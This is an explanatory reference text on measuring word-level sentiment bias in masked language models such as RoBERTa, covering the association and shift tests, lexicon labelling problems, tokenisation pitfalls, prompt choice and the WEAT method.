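# Measuring the sentiment bias of single words in masked language models

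## What the two tests measure

*Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts* (Garg, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) uses two tests to show that RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook AI published in 2019, treats the word "speculation" as negative. The word is neutral in the researchers' sentiment lexicon, which they compiled from word lists with human labels. In the first test, the smaller version of RoBERTa completed the sentence "It was ..." after 2,000 favourable and 2,000 unfavourable reviews of films, food and other products. "Speculation" was a clearly more likely completion after the unfavourable reviews, as were "cheese" and "carrots". In the second test, the researchers added "speculation" to the end of the reviews ten or fifteen times. It was among the ten of their 400 neutral words that most pushed the model's verdicts towards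 "negative".

This kind of lean is called a word-level sentiment bias. Two tests measure it: the Sentiment Association Test (the association test) and the Sentiment Shift Test (the shift test). Both come from that 2022 paper, whose experiments cover RoBERTa-base and the larger RoBERTa-large, each as published and after extra training on sentiment examples. Both tests depend on how the model fills in a blank.

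### Tokens and masked prediction

RoBERTa processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from the model's vocabulary. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) uses byte-pair encoding, which picks the pieces by statistical analysis of a large body of text. The resulting vocabulary has about 50,000 entries and can represent any input. Common words usually have their own entry, while rarer ones are split into two or more. According to Hugging Face's documentation page, *RoBERTa base model*, the model treats "english" and "English" as different inputs, which is why a list of test words can include forms such as "Possible" and "PEOPLE".

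A masked language model is trained to predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. BERT, from 2018, was the first, and RoBERTa is essentially BERT trained for longer on more text. During training, a program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at each of the selected positions, and the program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right tokens slightly more probable. RoBERTa was trained this way on 160 gigabytes of books, Wikipedia articles, news and web pages, without human labels. If the model is biased against the word "cheese", the bias presumably comes from the words that appear around it in ordinary writing.

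For each blank, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Hugging Face gives the example "Hello I'm a [MASK] model." RoBERTa-base gives "male" the highest probability, 0.33. "Female" follows at 0.05, then "professional", "fashion" and "Russian" at 0.03 to 0.04, and every other token gets less.

The arithmetic behind these figures is short. From the whole sentence the model computes a list of numbers, the vector $\mathbf{h}$, for the position of the blank. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector $\mathbf{w}_v$ of its own, which the model learned in training. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token a score, $\mathbf{w}_v \cdot \mathbf{h}$, and the following formula turns the scores into probabilities:

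$$p([\text{MASK}] = v) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_v \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_{u} \exp(\mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

The denominator sums over all the tokens $u$ in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1 and most of them are tiny. An even split among 50,000 tokens would give each one 0.00002. A word can be many times more likely in one context than in another and still be very unlikely in both.

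### A sentiment classifier without further training

This training doesn't use labels for positive or negative reviews, but *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) gets a sentiment label from the model by adding a prompt to the review, a short text with a blank for the model to fill. With the prompt "It was [MASK].", the review "No reason to watch", an example from *Prompting*, The Gradient's magazine introduction to the method, becomes "No reason to watch. It was [MASK]." The method then compares the model's probabilities for two label words in the blank, "great" and "terrible", and ignores all other words. If "terrible" is more probable, the review counts as negative. Other prompts and pairs of label words work the same way; *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) illustrates the method with "Overall, it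 was a [MASK] movie." and the words "good" and "bad".

Because both label words share the denominator in the formula above, it cancels when one divides one probability by the other:

$$\frac{p(\text{great})}{p(\text{terrible})} = \exp\big((\mathbf{w}_{\text{great}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{terrible}}) \cdot \mathbf{h}\big)$$

So the verdict depends only on which label word has the higher score, even if other words, such as "long" or "okay", are far more likely to fill the blank. Because there is no neutral outcome, a review with no opinion in it, or a text that isn't a review at all, still comes out as positive or negative. These results can favor one label. The Gradient cites a finding that GPT-3, a much larger model, tends to return "positive" when the input is just "N/A".

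Gao and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large, without training on labelled examples, correctly classifies 83.6% of the sentences in SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Always giving the more common label would get 50.9% right. Conventional training on the full set of labelled examples raises the model's accuracy to 95.0%. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, its accuracy without such training drops to 35.0%.

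For measuring bias, though, the lack of training is an advantage. A conventional classifier adds a layer on top of the model (2,048 new parameters for RoBERTa-large with two classes) that has to be trained on labelled reviews. If the classifier then scores "cheese" too low, the bias could come from those reviews. The prompt method adds no parameters, so any bias it finds comes from the model, the prompt or the label words.

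### What counts as word-level sentiment bias

A neutral word here is one that a human-made sentiment lexicon marks as neither positive nor negative. Word-level sentiment bias is a model's positive or negative treatment of a neutral word. This definition always treats the human label as correct. For example, "deadly" is on the neutral list of Garg and colleagues, and it tops the negative ranking for RoBERTa-base in the shift test. Most readers would say that the model is right and the list is wrong, but the definition still counts this as bias. It is therefore safer to think of a biased word as a disagreement between a model and a lexicon, which someone then has to investigate.

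Gao and colleagues found an early hint of this bias in a pilot experiment. They replaced "great" and "terrible" with "cat" and "dog" and gave RoBERTa-large 16 training examples of each class. Accuracy on SST-2 averaged 91.5% with "cat" as the positive word and 86.2% with "dog" as the positive word. The researchers could not explain why RoBERTa would treat cats as more positive than dogs. The results for "dog" varied a lot between sets of training examples, so the experiment is only weak evidence of a bias.

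Researchers use "bias" for several related things, the best known being bias about social groups. For example, Hugging Face warns that RoBERTa-base completes "The man worked as a ..." with "mechanic" or "waiter", while its top two completions for "The Black woman worked as a ..." are "waitress" and "prostitute". This is a bias because the completions differ between two groups of people. A word-level test instead compares a word with its own human label, and the word can be unrelated to people, such as "carrots". The two kinds of bias overlap slightly because the lists of neutral words include names of groups. "Jordanian" and "Episcopal", for instance, are both among the ten most positive words for RoBERTa-large in the shift test.

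A related measure is the sentiment of text that a model generates. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, a model that writes from left to right, generate 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker. They did the same for an accountant and scored all the continuations with Google's sentiment service. The texts about the baker scored as more positive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of scores were 0.13 apart. This distance is the gap between the shares of texts scoring above a cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The association and shift tests use no outside scorer such as Google's service, and RoBERTa produces nothing longer than one token in them.

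"Sentiment bias" can also describe how a classifier handles whole reviews. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) defines bias as the difference between a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews and its accuracy on negative ones. The three large language models in that study were more accurate on negative French product reviews than on positive ones. A classifier could have either this accuracy gap or a bias on particular neutral words without having the other.

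### Who could be harmed

Garg and colleagues name market analysis and chatbots as applications where a subtle bias could change the conclusion. For example, a classifier might score "cheese" and "carrots" as slightly negative, an error too small for anyone to notice in a single text. A grocer's customers mention these words much more often than a furniture shop's customers do, so a dashboard that compares average sentiment across many texts would show a lower score for the grocer because of what it sells.

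Financial text contains many words that can cause this error. "Risk", "volatility" and "liability" have financial meanings that general-purpose sentiment lexicons miss, according to *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026), and in a company report they are often plain description. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a model may associate wording such as "revenue increased to" with good news even when what increased was a cost. This matters because trading platforms use FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to finance.

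Classifiers do misread neutral text in practice. *Comparative Evaluation of Embedding Representations for Financial News Sentiment Analysis* (2025) tested several classifiers on financial headlines and found that they labeled 43% of the neutral ones as positive. This seems to have happened because positive headlines were the largest group in the training set, so the figure illustrates the kind of error an investor would see but provides little evidence about single words.

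RoBERTa's biases still matter at the end of 2026 because people still use the model, although it dates from 2019 and far more capable systems are available. Small masked models take little computing power to run over large volumes of text, and Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, list BERT and RoBERTa among the most widely used models of their type. According to its Hugging Face page, RoBERTa-base was downloaded about ten million times in a single month, and its biases carry over to every version fine-tuned from it. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) includes RoBERTa among five models for scoring stock news, and Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, used a RoBERTa classifier to sort 17,012 app reviews by sentiment.

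### The two tests in brief

The association test measures how the probability the model assigns to a word differs between positive and negative reviews. The test adds "It was [MASK]" to each review and records the probability of the tested word, such as "speculation", in the blank. If that probability is clearly higher on average after the negative reviews, the word counts as negative for the model. The word itself never appears in the input.

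The shift test measures how adding a word to a review changes the label the model predicts. Here "speculation" is part of the input. It is repeated several times at the end of the review, before the usual prompt, and the model chooses between "great" and "terrible" to fill the blank. The test counts how many reviews get a different label than they did without the added word.

A word could plausibly score well on one test and badly on the other. "It was speculation" is a natural way to dismiss something, which may be enough to make "speculation" likely after a bad review, but adding the word to a good review might not make that review less positive.

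### Mean, standard deviation and significance

This report uses three statistical terms throughout. The mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by their count. The standard deviation measures how far the numbers typically lie from their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. A difference between two groups is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time.

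The cat and dog experiment illustrates the first two. Gao and colleagues repeated each run with five different samples of training examples. Mean accuracy was 91.5% with "cat" as the positive word (standard deviation 1.4 points) and 86.2% with "dog" (standard deviation 5.4 points). The 5.3-point gap between the means is slightly less than one standard deviation of the "dog" results, which is the reason for caution in concluding that RoBERTa associates "cat" with positive sentiment more than "dog".

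With thousands of reviews, almost any difference in sentiment is statistically significant. Hossain and colleagues compared Android and iPhone reviews and found a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times, but it was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they rightly called negligible. With 2,000 reviews on each side, as in the 2022 experiments, a difference of that size would still be significant at the 5% level (this reference's own calculation). The association test instead flags a word only when the two means differ by a chosen number of standard deviations. The lowest threshold that Garg and colleagues tried was 0.5.

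## Choose the words, the reviews and the prompt

For the two tests, Garg and colleagues needed words whose sentiment people had already judged and reviews with a known verdict. They used these materials:

| Material | Source | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | VADER | 400 | Check that the tests work |
| Negative words | VADER | 400 | Check that the tests work |
| Neutral words | MPQA | 400 | The words under test |
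| Reviews | IMDB, Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 | 2,000 positive, 2,000 negative | Contexts for the words |

### Positive and negative words

VADER is a sentiment lexicon that Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014 for scoring social media posts. Ten people rated each candidate entry from -4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the lexicon gives the mean. According to the *VADER* page in the documentation for sentibank, a lexicon library, Hutto and Gilbert kept 7,517 entries, all with nonzero means, so a study needs another source for neutral words. VADER also contains emoticons, acronyms and slang, most of which are useless as completions of "It was ...".

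To check that the model's probabilities follow sentiment at all, Garg and colleagues took 400 strongly positive and 400 strongly negative words from VADER. For each review, they calculated the mean probability of the positive words in the blank and subtracted the mean probability of the negative words. With RoBERTa-base, the difference averaged 0.0082 after positive reviews and -0.00019 after negative ones. Both signs are right, but the first figure is 43 times the size of the second (this reference's own calculation), so negative words were barely more probable than positive ones after a negative review. After extra training on sentiment examples, the figures were closer in size, at 0.0011 and -0.00079.

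This check could be stronger, because a few very common words, such as "good", can dominate an average over 400 words, and the average doesn't show whether any particular word gets the correct label. A new study can instead run both tests on each of the 800 words and report how often each test gives the wrong label. Without that error rate, it is hard to interpret a flag on a neutral word.

### Where the neutral labels come from

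Garg and colleagues say they drew the neutral words from the MPQA opinion corpus, citing Deng and Wiebe's 2015 paper, *MPQA 3.0*. That resource is a set of 70 news documents and has no labels for words on their own. Annotators marked the phrases that express someone's attitude and the people or events the attitude is about. In a sentence about an Imam's fatwa against Salman Rushdie, for example, they marked "issued the fatwa against" as negative and Rushdie as one of its targets.

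The MPQA project distributes its word labels as a separate download, the *Subjectivity Lexicon*. *Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2009) describes the lexicon as having more than 8,000 single words, each labelled by whether it evokes something positive, something negative, both or neither when out of context. Only 6.9% are neutral, or about 550 words by this reference's own calculation, so a list of 400 neutral words would use up most of them.

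The neutral words are also an unusual set, because the lexicon covers words that can signal an opinion, an emotion or a speculation. Its neutral entries include verbs such as "feel" and "think" and intensifiers such as "deeply" and "entirely", but it leaves out most everyday nouns. In a mailing list reply, *corpus of rated words*, Wiebe (2007) adds that the group left out words from an older lexicon when it found them "to be too often neutral to include".

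Some of the 2022 words fit this description well, such as "entirely", "speculation", "conjecture", "notion" and "opinions", but "carrots", "vodka", "December" and "Jordanian" don't. So at least part of the list probably came from somewhere else, perhaps the text of the news articles.

If the neutral words were collected from neutral passages, that would be a problem, because a word can be neutral in a particular sentence without being neutral in general. Wilson and colleagues give the example "Gavin Elementary School was condemned in April 2004", in which "condemned" expresses no opinion. Of 3,761 sampled uses of words from their lexicon, 2,284 were neutral in context, and in 65% of those the word itself had a positive or negative label (this reference's calculation from their counts). News reports about a deadly virus use "deadly" in the same factual way. This would explain how "deadly"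 ended up on a neutral list, although Garg and colleagues don't describe how they selected the words.

### Checking the labels against human ratings

Besides "deadly", the neutral list includes other doubtful entries, such as "screaming", "overweight", "plight", "adversity" and "precious". Anyone can check such labels against large collections of valence ratings, which record how pleasant or unpleasant people find a word. Two of these collections cover most common English words. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes the larger one. sentibank's *Norms of Valence, Arousal and Dominance (NoVAD)* summarizes the other, which Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert published in 2013.

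| | NRC VAD v2 | Warriner norms |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 55,001 words and phrases | 13,915 words in dictionary form |
| Scale | -1 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Neutral point | 0 | 5 |
| What people rated | The feelings a word is often associated with | How they felt while reading the word |
| Raters per word | About 8 | About 20 |

The instructions to raters show what a neutral score means. In Mohammad's survey, 0 stood for "not associated with positive or negative feelings", and the negative feelings listed included unhappiness and sickness. Raters following those instructions seem unlikely to settle on 0 for "deadly", "plight" or "adversity". *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions for the Warriner norms, in which raters chose the midpoint if they felt "completely neutral, neither happy nor sad". By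 that standard, "precious" is probably positive rather than neutral. "Screaming" and "overweight" are more arguable, since people scream at concerts and suitcases can be overweight.

When a word such as "deadly" is wrongly labelled neutral, a model appears more biased the better it has learned the word's meaning. Of the ten words that the shift test ranked as most negative for RoBERTa-base with five repetitions, at least "deadly", "screaming" and "plight" may be mislabelled in this way. Garg and colleagues' main finding is that 157 of the 400 neutral words (39.25%) show a bias, and they treat every such word as a fault in the model.

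Choosing the neutral words from the ratings would be safer, but this requires a cut-off, and the choice isn't obvious. Warriner and colleagues showed their raters some calibration words with known scores from an older list, including "industry" (5.07), "icebox" (5.67) and "hat" (5.69). A rule that accepts only words within half a point of 5 would keep "industry" and drop the other two. A very narrow band makes little sense, because the ratings are uncertain. If the eight or so raters of a word in NRC VAD typically differ from their mean by one step on the seven-step answer scale, the word's final score has a standard error of about 0.12 (this reference's own calculation).

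The mean alone isn't enough either, because a word can average 5 when everyone finds it neutral or when half the raters like it and half dislike it. sentibank notes that ratings vary more for neutral words than for extreme ones. The Warriner file gives a standard deviation for each word, so a study can require a small one. For words in neither collection, VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* recommends finding ten independent raters. A study also needs to check which version of a file it uses. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* lists the 2018 scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the 2025 scores on a scale from -1 to 1, so a score of 0.5 is neutral in the 2018 version and clearly positive in the 2025 version.

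Even good ratings apply to a word's usual sense, and reviews may use another. Wilson and colleagues point out that "cool" is praise for a car but a complaint about someone's manner. The association test flagged "turkey" and "vanilla" as negative, but a "turkey" can also be a failed film, and "It was vanilla" can mean that something was dull. RoBERTa may simply have learned these uses. Before the test, someone who knows how reviewers write should read the list and mark or remove such words.

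### One blank holds one token

In the association test, the model fills the blank with a single token, so only words with their own vocabulary entry have a probability there. RoBERTa's vocabulary treats the space before a word as part of the token, so "cheese" after "was" and "cheese" at the start of a text are different inputs. Only the version with the space belongs in the blank, and a program that omits the space will look up a different entry or split the word into pieces.

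This may have happened in 2022, when the association test flagged "ander" as negative for RoBERTa-large. "Ander" isn't an English word, but "pander", "slander" and "commander" end in it. Either a program split a longer word and kept one piece, or somebody took entries straight from the model's vocabulary. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers handled tokens. In either case, nobody rated "ander" as neutral, so its result is meaningless.

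The simplest solution is to drop every word of more than one token. The cost is a list that leans towards common words. To keep a longer word in the association test, one can give the model as many blanks as the word has tokens and fill them from left to right. For a word made of the tokens $t_1$ and $t_2$ after a review $r$, the probability is

$$p(t_1 t_2 \mid r) = p(t_1 \mid r, \text{two blanks}) \times p(t_2 \mid r, t_1, \text{one blank})$$

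Words with more tokens get smaller probabilities this way, because each extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1. This does little harm as long as the study only compares each word's probability after positive reviews with the same word's probability after negative reviews. Comparing the raw probabilities of a one-token and a three-token word would be a mistake. Using only the first token in place of the whole word is also risky, since many unrelated words can begin with it.

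The shift test has no such restriction, because the word is part of the input. But fifteen copies of a three-token word add 45 tokens to a review, compared with 15 for a one-token word, and the extra length may change the model's prediction. Checking for this effect requires a control text of equal length.

### Capital letters, grammar and frequency

The 2022 list contains "PEOPLE", "Possible", "Minor", "Saint", "Destiny" and "Circle". RoBERTa learned these capitalized forms from different contexts than the lowercase ones. "Saint" and "Destiny" occur in names and titles, while a reviewer who writes "PEOPLE" is probably adding emphasis. Human lexicons usually don't make this distinction, and VADER's software converts words to lowercase before looking them up. So a flag on "Minor" is based on comparing the model's treatment of "Minor" with people's judgment of "minor". Lowercase words are the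 better choice unless the study is about capitalization, and names can be left out.

Inflected forms raise a milder version of the same issue. The Warriner norms list only dictionary forms, on the assumption that people feel much the same about "carrots" as about "carrot". This is reasonable for plurals but worth checking for verbs.

Some verbs also don't fit the blank. "Utilizes" and "attaches" are on the neutral list, but neither can follow "It was". The model gives such words tiny probabilities, which are a poor measure of sentiment. With a threshold of one standard deviation, the association test flagged only "shone" as positive in three of the four models, though reviewers wouldn't normally write "It was shone" to praise a film or a meal. In the fourth model, it flagged only "sovereignty".

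Rare words, like ungrammatical ones, have such small probabilities that a handful of reviews can determine the average. Both rating collections mainly include words that at least 70% of people know, which removes the most obscure ones. A study that compares groups of words, such as food words and finance words, should also match the groups for frequency, or it may measure how common the words are rather than their sentiment bias.

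### Choosing the reviews

Garg and colleagues mixed reviews of several subjects so that no single subject would define "positive" and "negative". They give the total number of reviews for each sentiment but not how many came from each source. If restaurant reviews make up a larger share of the negative reviews than of the positive ones, food words will be more probable after negative reviews for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

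A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the probability of "cheese" in the blank depends only on whether a review is about food. A share $p$ of the positive reviews and a share $q$ of the negative reviews are about food. The gap between the two mean probabilities, measured in standard deviations of the positive group, is then

$$\frac{q - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

With $p = 0.25$ and $q = 0.5$, the gap is 0.58, enough for a negative flag at 0.5, the lowest threshold in the 2022 experiments. To reach their highest threshold, 1.5, $q$ would have to be about 0.9 (the gap and this value of $q$ are this reference's own calculations). RoBERTa-base treated "cheese" as negative at 1.5, so an uneven mix of sources by itself would have to be extreme to explain that result.

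Even if each website supplies equal numbers of good and bad reviews, the two kinds may mention different things. A happy diner may write that everything was wonderful, while an unhappy one lists the cold chips and the rubbery cheese, which makes "cheese" more likely after complaints. One remedy is to pair a positive and a negative review of the same product or restaurant. Another is to leave out reviews that already contain the tested word. Running the test separately on each source also helps. If "cheese" comes out as negative after restaurant reviews but not after film reviews, the subject matter is a likelier explanation than sentiment bias.

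IMDB reviews can be longer than the 512 tokens RoBERTa accepts at once. By default, the usual software cuts the excess from the end, where both tests add their text. If the prompt is cut, the model has no blank to fill. If the program trims the review and the appended words together and then adds the prompt, the blank remains, but some or all of the copies of the word may be cut. The longest reviews would then show little or no change, whatever the word.

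The solution is to trim the review before adding anything else. Two tokens go to the markers at the start and end of the input, four to "It was [MASK]." and fifteen to the copies of a one-token word, which leaves 491 for the review (this reference's own calculation). The version without the added word needs the same trimmed review, or the shift test compares two different texts. Trimming from the beginning is often better, because many reviewers put their verdict at the end. Garg and colleagues don't mention how they dealt with long reviews.

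Using single sentences also avoids the problem. *A Simple Yet Strong Domain-Agnostic De-bias Method for Zero-Shot Sentiment Classification* (Zhao, Nasukawa and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 sentences each from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, all labelled positive or negative. But a short sentence influences the prediction less than a long review does, so fifteen copies of any word may outweigh it.

### Choosing the prompt and the label words

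Garg and colleagues tried "the review was [MASK]" and "I [MASK] it" before choosing "It was [MASK]." They say prompts with more context made bias harder to identify because the context dominated the prediction, but they give no figures for this comparison.

The explanation is plausible for "the review was", which invites words that describe a review, such as "helpful" or "short", instead of the product. It is less plausible for "I [MASK] it", which is no longer than the prompt they chose. That prompt needs a verb, so nouns and adjectives such as "cheese" and "overweight" don't fit, and neither do "great" and "terrible". This makes it unsuitable for this word list however much context it supplies.

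Later results confirm that small changes in wording matter, but don't show that the shortest prompt is best. Zhao and colleagues tested RoBERTa without further training on four sets of positive and negative sentences, using two prompts with three label words each. The table gives the percentage of sentences the model classified correctly.

| Source | "It was ..." (good, ok, bad) | "The sentiment is ..." (positive, neutral, negative) |
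|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 81.7 | 89.0 |
| Yelp | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| Amazon | 82.7 | 89.0 |
| SST-2 | 68.2 | 81.0 |

The longer prompt was better on all four, by 6 to 13 points. The label words changed along with the prompt, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompt alone. Label words do seem to matter. Gao and colleagues got 83.6% on SST-2 from RoBERTa-large with "It was" and the pair "great" and "terrible", compared with 68.2% here, although the third option here, "ok", may account for part of the difference.

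Some of the gap came from the model's general lean towards particular answers. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the model's probabilities using 300 short phrases from film dialogue, such as "thank you so much". Accuracy with "It was" then rose to 92.2% on both Yelp and Amazon, nearly matching the other prompt's accuracy after the same correction. This lean matters for the shift test because a model that already favors one label will flip to it more easily.

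"The sentiment is" could work well as the prompt for the shift test, which needs an accurate verdict, but not for the association test, where "The sentiment is cheese" is such an odd sentence that there would be little probability to compare. Researchers can use a different prompt for each test, as long as they don't attribute every disagreement between the tests to the word itself.

The same experiments support the choice of RoBERTa over BERT. BERT's accuracy on these four sets was between 56.5% and 63.3%, not much better than chance, so counting how often its predictions change is of little use.

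The choice of words needs checking as carefully as the choice of prompt. VADER contains thousands of positive and negative entries, and Garg and colleagues report results for one selection of 400 of each. Repeating the check on several random selections would show how much the results depend on the selection.

### A checklist for a new study

ModernBERT, released in December 2024, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so hardly any review needs trimming. But its vocabulary differs from RoBERTa's, so some words that are one token in ModernBERT are several in RoBERTa. To compare the two models, a study should use only words that are single tokens in both.

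1. Choose neutral words by their valence ratings, with a cut-off for the mean and another for the standard deviation. Fix both before running any test.
2. Have two people read the list for slang senses and for words that reviewers use as praise or complaint.
3. Convert the words to lowercase, remove names and fragments, and look up each token with its leading space, if the model's vocabulary uses one.
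4. Note each word's part of speech and frequency. In the association test, leave out words that can't follow "It was".
5. Take equal numbers of positive and negative reviews from every source, and keep the source label so that the results can be split later.
6. Trim the reviews before adding words or prompts, and confirm in the finished input that the blank and all the copies are there.
7. Measure the model's accuracy on the unaltered reviews, separately for positive and negative ones. If it is close to 50% on either, change the prompt or the model.
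8. Repeat the tests with at least two more prompts and another pair of label words, and report which words keep the same sign throughout.
9. Publish the word lists, the review identifiers and the exact model version.

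## Run the association test

Once the words, reviews and prompt are ready, the association test takes one calculation per review. Garg and colleagues adapted it from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), designed for an older kind of language model. Their 2022 version keeps WEAT's logic but measures association differently and has no significance test.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

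WEAT itself adapts a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant much faster than the reverse. In the 2017 paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan looked for the same pattern in word embeddings. An embedding is a vector of about 300 numbers that a program computes for each word from the words around it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

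The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word $w$, a set $A$ of pleasant words (such as "love" and "freedom") and a set $B$ of unpleasant words (such as "murder" and "filth"), the association score is

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{b})$$

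The score is positive if the word is closer to the pleasant words. To compare a group $X$ of flowers with a group $Y$ of insects, WEAT takes the difference between the groups' mean scores and divides it by the standard deviation over all the words in both groups. With $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ for the two means and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

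With 25 words in each of the four sets, Caliskan and colleagues got an effect size of 1.50 from GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The original experiment with 32 people gave 1.35, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because WEAT measures variation between words rather than between people.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier version of the paper, that the effect size cannot exceed 2. If all the flowers had one score and all the insects another, every word would be half the gap away from the overall mean. The standard deviation would be half the gap, so the effect size, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, would be 2.

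A permutation test checks whether the result could be due to chance. It pools the flowers and insects, splits them at random into two new groups of 25 and recomputes the difference. The p-value is the share of all possible splits that give a larger difference than the real one. Here it is below one in ten million.

### Scoring a single word

A bias test for "cheese" needs a score for one word, not for a group. Caliskan and colleagues provide one in a variant that later work calls the single-category WEAT. It divides the word's association score by the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pleasant and unpleasant words:

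$$d(w, A, B) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{b})}{\text{sd}_{x \in A \cup B} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x})}$$

In an invented example, a word has similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to two pleasant words and 0.1 and 0 to two unpleasant ones. The difference between the means, 0.25 and 0.05, divided by the standard deviation of all four numbers, 0.11, gives a score of 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. But four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so chance would produce this best possible split one time in six. With eight words on each side, the minimum that researchers usually require, there are 12,870 possible splits (this reference's own calculations).

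Caliskan and colleagues used the single-word score with male and female words in place of pleasant and unpleasant ones. Across 50 occupations, the score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women. *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) used the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words instead and added a permutation test that shuffles those 50 words. For 399 words that students had rated for pleasantness, the scores from seven sets of English embeddings correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.88. This is good evidence that text statistics contain the valence of single words.

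*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) still uses the score, in its unstandardized form, to test whether the language of 40 job postings is closer to male or female words.

### Why not use WEAT on RoBERTa?

GloVe gives "cheese" one vector, but BERT and RoBERTa give it a different vector in every sentence, so a researcher must first choose some sentences and a way of extracting the vector. The similarities between these vectors can also be misleading. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports that two random vectors from GPT-2 have an average cosine similarity of 0.997, compared with 0.19 in GloVe. When nearly all vectors point in the same direction, the small remaining differences may have little to do with meaning. Ono and colleagues rescaled the vectors of seven models, including RoBERTa-base, so that they varied equally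 in all directions, and repeated ten standard WEAT tests. More than 30% of the results gained or lost significance.

Replacing cosine similarity with another distance measure probably wouldn't help much. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, got nearly identical effects from cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, although they tested this on embeddings with one vector per word.

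A masked language model offers a more direct measure, because its training consists of assigning probabilities to words. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used these probabilities to measure gender bias in BERT. They gave the model "[MASK] is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he". Since "he" may be common in any sentence of this form, they also recorded its probability in "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and took the logarithm of the ratio:

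$$\text{association} = \log \frac{p(\text{he} \mid \text{[MASK] is a programmer})}{p(\text{he} \mid \text{[MASK] is a [MASK]})}$$

The bias is the difference between this number for "he" and for "she". Kurita and colleagues ran five of the standard comparisons on BERT, including flowers versus insects. They found a significant association in all five with the probability method and in none with WEAT.

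The setup of the comparison slightly favors the new method. Kurita and colleagues replaced the long lists of flowers and names with a few words such as "flower", "he" and "she" to keep the sentences grammatical. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024) point out in *The BIAS Detection Framework* that they also calculated the standard deviation over different words, so the effect sizes of the two methods aren't on the same scale. Still, the new method produced five significant results and the old one produced none, which is a strong reason to prefer probabilities for a masked model. Researchers still use the approach. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) measures the association between gender and personality traits with the same pair of probabilities.

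### What the 2022 test keeps and what it changes

Garg and colleagues also use probabilities, but they compare a word's association with whole positive and negative reviews. They assume that a word is positive for the model if it "consistently shows a stronger association" with positive reviews, and negative if the reverse is true.

| | Single-category WEAT | Association test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative poles | 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words | 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews |
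| Strength of association | Cosine similarity | Probability in the blank |
| Unit for the gap between means | Standard deviation over both poles together | Standard deviation over one pole |
| Largest possible gap | 2 units | No limit |
| Result | A score | A positive flag, a negative flag or none |
| Significance test | Permutation test | None |

Both measures of association use the dot product of two vectors. RoBERTa's score for a token in the blank is the dot product of the token's vector and $\mathbf{h}$, which depends on the whole review. Cosine similarity uses the vector for "love" or "murder" instead of $\mathbf{h}$, and divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. RoBERTa also turns its score into a probability with an exponential function. If the score of "cheese" rises by 1 and the denominator stays the same, its probability rises by a factor of 2.7. A few reviews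 can therefore have a much greater influence on a mean probability than on a mean cosine.

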